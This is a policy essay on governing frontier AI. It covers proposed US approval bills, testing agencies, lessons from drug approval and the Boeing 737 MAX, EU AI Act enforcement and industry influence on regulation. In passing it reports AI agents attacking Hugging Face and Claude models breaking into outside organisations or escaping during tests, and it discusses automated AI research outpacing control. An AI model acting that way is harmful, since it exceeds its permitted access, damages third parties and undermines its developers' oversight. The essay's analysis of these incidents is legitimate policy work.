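The practice was still in place in December, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Developers cooperate although no statute requires it. They all know what happened to Anthropic, and a developer that refused to show officials a new model would have to consider that it might receive a similar letter.

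An informal system like this can respond quickly to a new danger, but it also lets officials treat companies differently. They could delay one developer's model and allow a similar one from a company with friends in government, which Khan and Roy would call rule by law. The delayed company would have trouble proving unfair treatment, since it could not point to a published test applied to both models.

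The government's main testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office.

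A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Closer ties to the White House may help the testers get a dangerous model stopped, but they also make it easier for the president's staff to influence a technical finding about a company the president likes or dislikes.

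The centre's size matters just as much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement binds developers only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up with new releases. METR's study of a single question at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If five developers each released four models a year and each model raised ten questions of that difficulty, the work would take about 5,500 person-weeks a year, or 120 full-time experts working 46 weeks each. The government could easily pay for them, but it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

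### Three bills in Congress

The three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. As recently as September, a Senate draft combined the power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

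| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | The model meets safety standards set by the government | The government approves the model | No binding federal safety standards |
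| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government |

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three with a formal Republican sponsor, Maloy. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it internally as well as before public release. Testing before internal deployment matters because a company can have thousands of copies of an unreleased model writing code and running experiments. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were in a test environment, so a rule covering only public release would not have applied to them, and even a check before internal deployment might have come too late.

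The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, could try to recover its losses from OpenAI without proving that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. This would give developers a reason to be careful even when evaluators miss something.

The revised FRONTIER Act would rely more on penalties and reporting. It would add civil penalties for near misses and require developers to report more types of incident, including deception by a model, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The broader reporting rule could close the gap in California's law, which did not require the July attack to be reported. But a fine for a near miss would give a company a reason not to report it. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a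 system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and the authorities learn about dangers they would otherwise have missed.

Supporters of regulation disagree about whether testers should be government or private. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers would work better. Whether it would depends on what the verifiers compete for, since auditors in Gujarat competed for the factories' business by being lenient. Government testing would avoid this problem, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks it could also be faster while there are only about five frontier developers.

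The SAFE draft's main weakness is its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, developers could release models until September 2028 without meeting the new standards.

Until then, the government would have to rely mainly on the emergency power. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI points out that applying this wording takes judgement and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would be enough. Vague wording helps the government act against a danger nobody foresaw, but also makes it easier for a company to challenge an order in court, or for an administration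 to use the power against a company it dislikes.

### Limits on automated AI research

The SAFE draft covers more than individual models. It would let the Commerce Department's testing centre require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit the inputs they use to develop frontier models, or maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

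The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. Suppose a developer needs six months to learn to control each new generation of models. If a generation takes a year to develop, the developer can learn to control it before the next one arrives. If automated research cuts that year to three months, the developer will have two more generations by the time it can control the first.

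A limit on capabilities would be hard to enforce because nobody can measure their growth precisely. If the legal limit were twice the earlier pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic would have been too uncertain to show whether the company was breaking it. A company near the limit could also choose tests on which its new model showed little improvement.

Limits on inputs would be easier to check. A regulator might, for instance, limit growth in the computing power a developer uses for automated research to 20 per cent a quarter, which would let it roughly double in a year (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Cloud bills and data-centre records would provide much of the evidence, though an inspector would have to stop the company from labelling research as customer service. The limit also wouldn't cover efficiency gains, so research could still speed up if the company's researchers found a way to get twice as much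 from each chip.

A rule on human oversight would need similar care. An engineer who had to approve 480 code changes in an eight-hour day would have one minute for each. The company could truthfully report that a human had approved every change, even though the AI had made nearly all the decisions.

Developers have strong reasons to resist these limits, since faster research keeps them ahead of their rivals. Each might accept a limit if it were sure its rivals were obeying too, but internal research is much harder for rivals to observe than products. A limit that applied only to American companies would also help their Chinese competitors. California's governor proposed in November that the state should also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Bureau of AI, but a state would have the same problem with developers elsewhere.

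### How drug approval gives a regulator power

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows how a regulator can control access to a market for decades. Before testing a new drug on people, a company must give the agency its plans, and the agency can stop the tests. The company usually runs trials in three phases, from a few dozen people to several thousand. It then submits its results, including data on individual patients. FDA staff reanalyse the data and may inspect the hospitals and factories. The agency aims to complete a standard review within about ten months of accepting the application.

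Drug companies do most of the testing themselves, and the FDA's power comes from seeing the underlying evidence and being able to refuse approval. Until 1962, a company could normally start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected, so delay favoured the company. Since then, the company has needed the agency's approval, so every month of disagreement reduces its sales and does the agency relatively little harm.

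In August 2024, for example, the FDA declined to approve MDMA (ecstasy) as part of a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. It asked the developer, Lykos Therapeutics, for another large trial. Lykos could not sell the treatment while it disputed the decision, and it soon cut about three-quarters of its staff.

Requiring approval has drawbacks for patients as well as companies. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the 1962 law had reduced the number of new drugs by more than half and had done patients more harm than good. Critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also happened in other countries. The disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody can identify the people who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. Since the victims of a harmful drug are easier to see, officials have a reason to be too cautious, and an AI regulator would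 have the same incentive.

An approval agency can also be too close to the companies it regulates. In 2021, the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although none of its 11 outside advisers had voted to rely on the company's main trial. A congressional investigation later criticised the agency's unusually close work with Biogen. Some hospitals refused to give the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned it in 2024. These buyers could act as a horizontal check after the approval because the FDA's evidence and its advisers' objections were public.

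AI models would be harder to approve than drugs for at least two reasons. First, a drug has a fixed formula and a particular use, while a developer may change a model every few weeks and customers use it for thousands of purposes. The regulator would have to decide which changes needed a new approval. Second, an unapproved model can do damage from inside the company, while an unapproved drug does little harm in a laboratory.

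### How Boeing's staff certified the 737 MAX

Boeing also needed government approval for its 737 MAX airliner, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave in March 2017. Two of the planes then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. The pilots in the first crash had never been told that MCAS existed.

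The FAA had left much of the certification to Boeing. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who could carry out checks on the agency's behalf. By November 2016, the agency had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change.

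Boeing also had a financial reason to play the software down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane, or $280 million on an order of 280, if pilots of older 737s needed simulator training to fly the MAX. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of employees who did checks for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

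There are real arguments for delegation. After the second crash, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also knew the plane better than anyone else. Delegation had worked well enough for decades, and flying became extremely safe in that time. But delegation depended on employees being able to report bad news about a product their employer urgently wanted to sell.

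Approval remained a powerful tool even though the FAA had used it badly. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX first and other countries followed, with the United States among the last. The planes stayed grounded for 20 months in the US, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf and banned improper pressure on them. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped how many Boeing could build each month, a penalty much like the cap on TD Bank's assets.

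### Are the bills closer to drug approval or to Boeing?

The FDA and the FAA both had the legal power to keep a product off the market. They differed mainly in who examined the evidence. An FDA reviewer works for the agency and can look at the original data, while much of what the FAA knew about the MAX came through Boeing employees.

By that measure, the SAFE draft is closest to drug approval, because government employees would do the testing and the model would have to meet government standards. But the draft would place evaluators inside companies, and people who work beside a developer's staff every day may come to see its problems from the developer's side or hope for a better-paid job there. Rotating evaluators between companies and having a separate team make the final decision would reduce these risks.

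The MONITOR Act has the drug law's most important feature, which is that a developer must wait for permission. Delay would hurt the developer, giving it a reason to answer questions quickly. But the government would rely on outside organisations for much of its evidence. If developers could choose and pay those organisations, the arrangement would become more like Boeing's, even though the testers would not work for the developer. Reforms like those in the Gujarat experiment would reduce that risk.

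The revised FRONTIER Act would give the government a less direct role in deciding whether a model is released. It guarantees independent verifiers access inside the companies, which Boeing's overseers often lacked in practice. But without binding federal standards, a verifier might find a serious weakness in a model and be unable to cite a rule it had broken. The government would then have to show that the model was dangerous enough to block, while the developer was already earning money from it or preparing to release it.

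Even under the SAFE draft, the testing centre could end up delegating most of its testing to AI developers if Congress gave it too few staff. The FAA handed most of the MAX's certification to Boeing gradually, as the project went on, and an AI regulator with a queue of models would be tempted to do the same.

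## Can the European Union enforce its rules on foreign companies?

The European Union can already order a developer to take a dangerous AI model off the European market, a power like the one the American bills would create. Its executive body, the European Commission, has had this power since 2 August 2026 but has not yet used it. Nearly all the companies it might order to withdraw a model are American, and many European businesses rely on their products.

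### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers must also give information to businesses that build on their models.

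The most capable models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, bring further duties. Their providers must:

- notify the Commission that they are developing such a model;
- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
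- protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft.

Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

None of these duties requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The developer can sell the model while officials are still reading its documents, so slow review helps the company, as it did in American drug regulation before 1962.

### The code of practice

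The Act's wording is broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, and report any serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

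Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. The first list of signatories included none of the leading Chinese developers.

A developer that sets its own risk limits can set them too high, just as it can under California's law. Three European non-profits complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But European officials, unlike California's, can demand access to the model and test it.

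### The Commission's powers and staff

The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical talks, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". If these fail, it can send a formal request for information. A company that ignores the request gets a second one, and the Commission can fine the company if it ignores the second request too. The Commission can also evaluate a model, using outside experts if necessary, or require the provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases, it can restrict sales of the model or have the model withdrawn.

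The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). For OpenAI, which had revenue of roughly $13 billion in 2025, the maximum would be $390 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. In the earlier example, a company of OpenAI's size gained $2.5 million by skipping a week-long safety assessment. Even a 1 per cent chance of the full European fine would outweigh that gain, since the expected fine would be $3.9 million.

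The fine is a weaker deterrent when a violation saves more time. Suppose a safety problem would delay a model by three months and cost the company a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, or $325 million. Waiting would be the less expensive choice only if the company put the chance of the maximum fine above 83 per cent. To prevent violations on that scale, the Commission would have to threaten the company's access to the EU market.

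The Commission has few people to find violations. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports 71 people in the AI Office's two units for compliance and advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

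By the earlier estimate, an American testing agency would need 120 full-time experts. The European unit could do less than a third of that work, so it will have to test only a few models or rely on the developers' own tests.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new law postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, by 16 months to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the duties now start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

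The amendment kept the duties on general-purpose models in force and kept the Commission's power to enforce them from August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the amendment did not roll back any rule that already applied. The amendment also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. Khan's framework suggests another possible reason: the high-risk rules impose costs on thousands of European businesses, which have influence with their own governments, while the rules for the most capable models mainly affect a few foreign companies. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules, but the EU delayed only the high-risk rules.

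### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the office asked some leading developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data or none, although the duty to publish one had applied for a year. That duty seems not to have been enough while nobody could punish violations.

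The harder cases are OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic, whose Claude models broke into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the summary in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the office asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

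On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then, the Commission had not announced a fine against any model provider under the Act.

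#### Does the Act cover tests inside a company?

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that a company does before putting a model on the market. Lawyers Constantin cites argue that this exclusion protects both companies, because their models escaped during tests.

The Commission could reply in at least two ways. First, the Act tells providers of the most capable models to reduce risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it, which would make little sense if everything before the sale were exempt. Second, the exclusion covers only the period before a model reaches the market. Stan reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it would find it harder to rely on the exclusion.

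A court may have to decide whether Europe's rules apply to models that companies haven't released to the public. If the companies win, the rules will have the same gap as an American law that covered only public release.

### What each side can threaten

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The companies and the US government have threats of their own. Most examples below come from disputes over other digital rules, because the AI Act's powers are so new.

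| Who acted | What they did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection regulator | In March 2023, ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later with new privacy options |
| European Commission | In September 2025, fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business | President Trump threatened a trade investigation |
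| Apple | In June 2024, held back its AI features from the EU, citing competition rules | The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025 |
| Meta | In July 2024, said it would not release its next models that handle images in the EU | Its 2025 licence for such models still excluded companies based there |
| President Trump | In August 2025, threatened countries that have digital taxes or rules with tariffs and limits on chip exports | The Commission fined Google a week and a half later |
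| US State Department | In December 2025, barred a former EU commissioner and four other Europeans from the United States | The EU condemned the ban and kept its rules |

Leaving Europe entirely would be an expensive way for a developer to avoid a fine. If a company with $13 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU (an invented share), leaving would cost it $2.6 billion a year, and the lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine in less than two months. Holding back one product is much cheaper, and Apple and Meta both did this while continuing to sell everything else.

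The Commission would also hurt Europeans if it ordered a popular model off the market. Businesses would have to switch suppliers, and the best substitutes would probably be American too. Europe had a similar disruption in June, when European customers too lost access to Fable 5 because of the US government's order to Anthropic, in which the EU had no say.

Trade restrictions may be the stronger American threat, because they can affect industries that have nothing to do with AI. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point on those goods would come to more than €5 billion a year, over ten times the largest fine OpenAI could face on its 2025 revenue. American importers would pay part of that, but German carmakers and French winemakers would still complain to their governments.

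The Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates on trade, so these complaints reach the people who decide on fines. In early September 2025, the threat of tariffs delayed its fine against Google by a few days, after its trade commissioner reportedly objected. Outsiders can't see how many cases officials never open because they expect a similar dispute.

### Why privacy cases gathered in Ireland

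Europe's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has a longer record of enforcement against American technology companies. It has applied since May 2018, and it allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

A company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main European office. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland, which attracted many of them with low corporate taxes and an English-speaking workforce. A German who complains about Facebook therefore depends on officials in Dublin. Ireland also relies on these companies, since about ten firms, most of them American, pay roughly half of its corporation tax.

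Critics accused the Irish regulator of being slow and lenient. It replied that the cases were complex and that Irish law obliged it to give companies a careful hearing. Both sides may be partly right, because a small agency that expects a long court case has good reason to be careful.

The GDPR has a remedy for a lenient regulator. The Irish regulator must show its draft decision to the other national regulators. If they object and the two sides cannot agree, a board of all the regulators settles the dispute by vote, and the Irish regulator must follow the result. The board first used this power in November 2020, in the Twitter case below.

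| Case | Inquiry or complaint began | Final decision | Ireland's proposed fine | Fine after the board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach | January 2019 | December 2020 | Up to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear information for users | December 2018 | September 2021 | €30 to 50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal grounds for personalised advertising | May 2018 | January 2023 | €28 to 36 million | €210 million |
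| Facebook, transfers of data to the US | August 2020 | May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

The other regulators made the fines much larger, and Ireland's regulator seems to have changed its proposals as a result. When it fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, no other regulator objected to its draft decision. The other regulators acted as horizontal checks in Khan and Roy's sense. They had similar legal standing to Ireland's, their own citizens were complaining, and their countries earned much less from the companies.

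The cases did not get faster, however. The TikTok inquiry took three years and eight months. A newer EU law normally limits such investigations to 15 months, but it doesn't apply until 2027.

The larger fines also brought in little money. By the start of 2026, Ireland had imposed more than €4 billion in data protection fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent. A company does not have to pay while it appeals, and appeals take years. If Meta earned 4 per cent a year on €1.2 billion during a three-year appeal, it would make €144 million, or 12 per cent of the fine.

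Ireland got quicker results when it tried to stop a practice instead of punishing it. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok model on Europeans' posts, and X agreed within days to suspend the training. An urgent court order would have taken effect at once, whereas a company can delay paying a fine by appealing.

### What the AI Act does differently

The Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so a developer can't choose a friendly regulator by opening an office in a particular country, such as Ireland. The Commission should also find it easier to collect its fines, because companies that appeal must normally either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

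But this arrangement lacks the check that made Ireland tougher. If the Commission goes easy on a developer for the sake of a trade deal, no board of national regulators can vote for a larger fine. A panel of 60 independent scientists, which held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model (European Commission), but it cannot make the Commission act.

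Central enforcement can also be slow. The Commission opened a case against X under its law on online platforms in December 2023 and issued a €120 million fine two years later. At that speed, an investigation of OpenAI that opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, and the company would probably have replaced the models involved several times by then.

### Does Europe export its rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules to other countries the "Brussels effect". In Bradford's account, a company that wants to sell in a large, strict market may find it cheaper to follow that market's rules everywhere than to make two versions of its product. This only works if the regulator can enforce its rules, customers can't easily move elsewhere, and the product is hard to split into separate versions for different countries.

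Frontier models meet the last condition only in part. A developer trains one model for the whole world, so if it tests the model for dangerous abilities or guards the weights better to satisfy the Commission, Americans benefit too. But it can easily release the model in the United States without releasing it in Europe. Europe's rules about how companies test and protect models are therefore more likely to take effect abroad than its rules about which models they may sell.

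There is some evidence that the EU's rules influence foreign companies. The leading American developers signed the code, except for Meta, which did not sign, and xAI, which signed only part of it. According to Euractiv, OpenAI also notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, so a European reporting duty applied to an accident that California's law had missed.

The opposing view is that Europe depends too much on American suppliers to use its strongest powers. It has no cloud provider or chip designer on the scale of the American ones, and *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the EU's plan for very large AI data centres had stalled. Before the new powers took effect, the EU's cybersecurity agency had to rely on an offer from Anthropic for access to its Mythos model (Agence Europe). Uuk reports that the Commission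 is also seeking a global agreement on AI, which suggests that its leaders don't expect the European market to be enough.

These views fit different parts of the law. Developers will probably answer requests, report incidents and do more testing, because this is a small burden compared with losing European customers. The Commission may well fine an American developer eventually, as it has fined Google. It is much less likely to order a leading model withdrawn unless the model has already done serious damage or European customers have a good alternative. If the Commission kept a leading model off the market for several months despite a threat of tariffs, that would be strong evidence that Europe's dependence on American suppliers matters less than it seems.

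## How do companies change rules before they are enforced?

A company that gets a rule weakened before it takes effect doesn't need to evade it later. Judging whether a rule is effective therefore requires looking at who shaped it and what they removed.

### What counts as capture

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit. For example, the board that licensed US airlines from 1938 admitted no new major airline in 40 years, which protected the existing airlines better than it protected passengers.

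Stigler's theory can lead to circular arguments, because an analyst can call any rule captured if a company likes it. In their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore ask analysts to show three things: what the public interest required, how the policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry acted deliberately to cause the move. New York's dropped audits meet the second and third tests fairly well. It is harder to show that the public interest required the audits, since the Gujarat experiment found that audits can be nearly worthless when the audited company pays for them.

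Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good. Most disputes over AI laws are about weak capture.

### Five ways to weaken a rule

Companies can change a rule most directly by lobbying over its wording, since a few words can decide a later court case. SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, originally required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a disaster. An amendment changed this to "reasonable care", so a developer whose model caused one could defend itself by showing it had taken sensible precautions.

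Campaign money can reward allies, but it may be more effective as a threat. Legislators who see a colleague lose after millions of dollars of hostile advertising may drop a bill before anyone spends money against them. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, one of its critics, and he lost. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI donors are following the crypto industry's model.

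Companies can also hire officials, or let them hope for a job. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that American lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients had evidently been paying for the connection. But the hope of a private-sector job may not make officials lenient. A later study found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who went on to join private law firms had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill.

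Companies' control of expertise is harder to see. A regulator that can't test a model itself has to rely on people who can, and many of them work for a developer or depend on one for money and computing power.

The last way is to have a more lenient authority override a strict one. In 2004, the federal regulator of national banks declared that state laws against predatory mortgages did not apply to those banks. Marco Di Maggio and colleagues later found that the banks responded by making more complicated, risky mortgages. Congress narrowed the regulator's power to override states in 2010, after the financial crisis.

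### What a count of news articles can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, list many more methods. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team sorted what it found there and in earlier research into 27 patterns of capture. They then labelled 100 articles and counted 249 instances. The articles came from two very different samples:

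| | 25 articles from the researchers' own collection | 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of capture | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention officials and companies swapping staff | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no capture | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying looks common in one sample and rare in the other, mainly because the researchers chose the first set for its relevance to capture. The Reuters articles came from a few months around three AI summits and the final talks on the EU's AI Act, when companies and ministers made many public statements. Neither sample can show how common capture is in AI policy as a whole, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise.

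The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which makes the final list more consistent but doesn't show that another team would produce the same one.

Some of the labels Birhane and colleagues use are broad. One covers companies that complain of unfair treatment, whether or not the complaint is justified. Their category "elusion of law" includes ignoring or misreading existing privacy and copyright rules, which is closer to evasion than to capture. The study doesn't test whether any of these methods changed a policy.

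It is more useful as a list of things to look for. The articles suggest, for example, that public arguments and private pressure often occur together. Complaints about "red tape" appeared in six articles that also reported lobbying and in six that also reported private meetings with officials.

### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The state could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first serious violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. A developer that spent $1 billion on that computing power would have faced a maximum penalty of $100 million for a first violation, compared with $1 million under California's current law.

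OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm occurred, and the legislature accepted many of them. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger, since a small model running part of a power grid could do more harm than a large one answering routine questions.

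That is a reasonable objection to compute thresholds. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and leaves out the audits and shutdown requirement. His stated reason therefore doesn't explain why the second bill was weaker. Industry opposition is a likelier explanation, though a group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto had also emphasised transparency.

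### Attempts to override the states

Developers have to defeat strict laws state by state, but a single federal law could override them all, which is called pre-emption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. If Congress sets a ceiling but requires little or nothing itself, the effect is close to having no rule.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
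| May to July 2025 | The House passes a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws | The Senate removes the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Republican leaders try to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill | They drop it for lack of support |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | State laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overturns them |
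| June 2026 | A Republican and a Democrat in the House draft a bill with three years of pre-emption | Not law by early December |
| September 2026 | A Senate draft pairs pre-emption with a power to block unsafe models | Not law by early December |

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, though Birhane and colleagues describe the December order as banning state AI regulation. The order told the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. In Khan's terms, it made holding out more expensive for the states. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, argues that no president or agency can erase these laws, and has opposed every federal attempt to do so since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

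The industry argues for a national rule because 50 sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage (The Next Web, 2026). A slowdown is plausible in principle, although the three state laws on frontier AI are much alike. Pre-emption would be less worrying if the federal rule were strict, but a safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind that draft, now sponsors one of the three pending bills that would leave stronger state laws in place.

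### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

With pre-emption stalled in Congress, both sides tried to change who was elected to it. They worked mainly through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By April, the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, received $40 million from Anthropic for its non-profit arm, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Campaign Legal Center's total of over $180 million in donations includes money from donors who want nearly opposite laws.

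Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on federal races, of which $27.9 million came from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives another tracker's total of $79 million. Many voters would not have known that the advertisements were connected to AI. One praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement, and another a Texas Republican for belonging to it (Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*).

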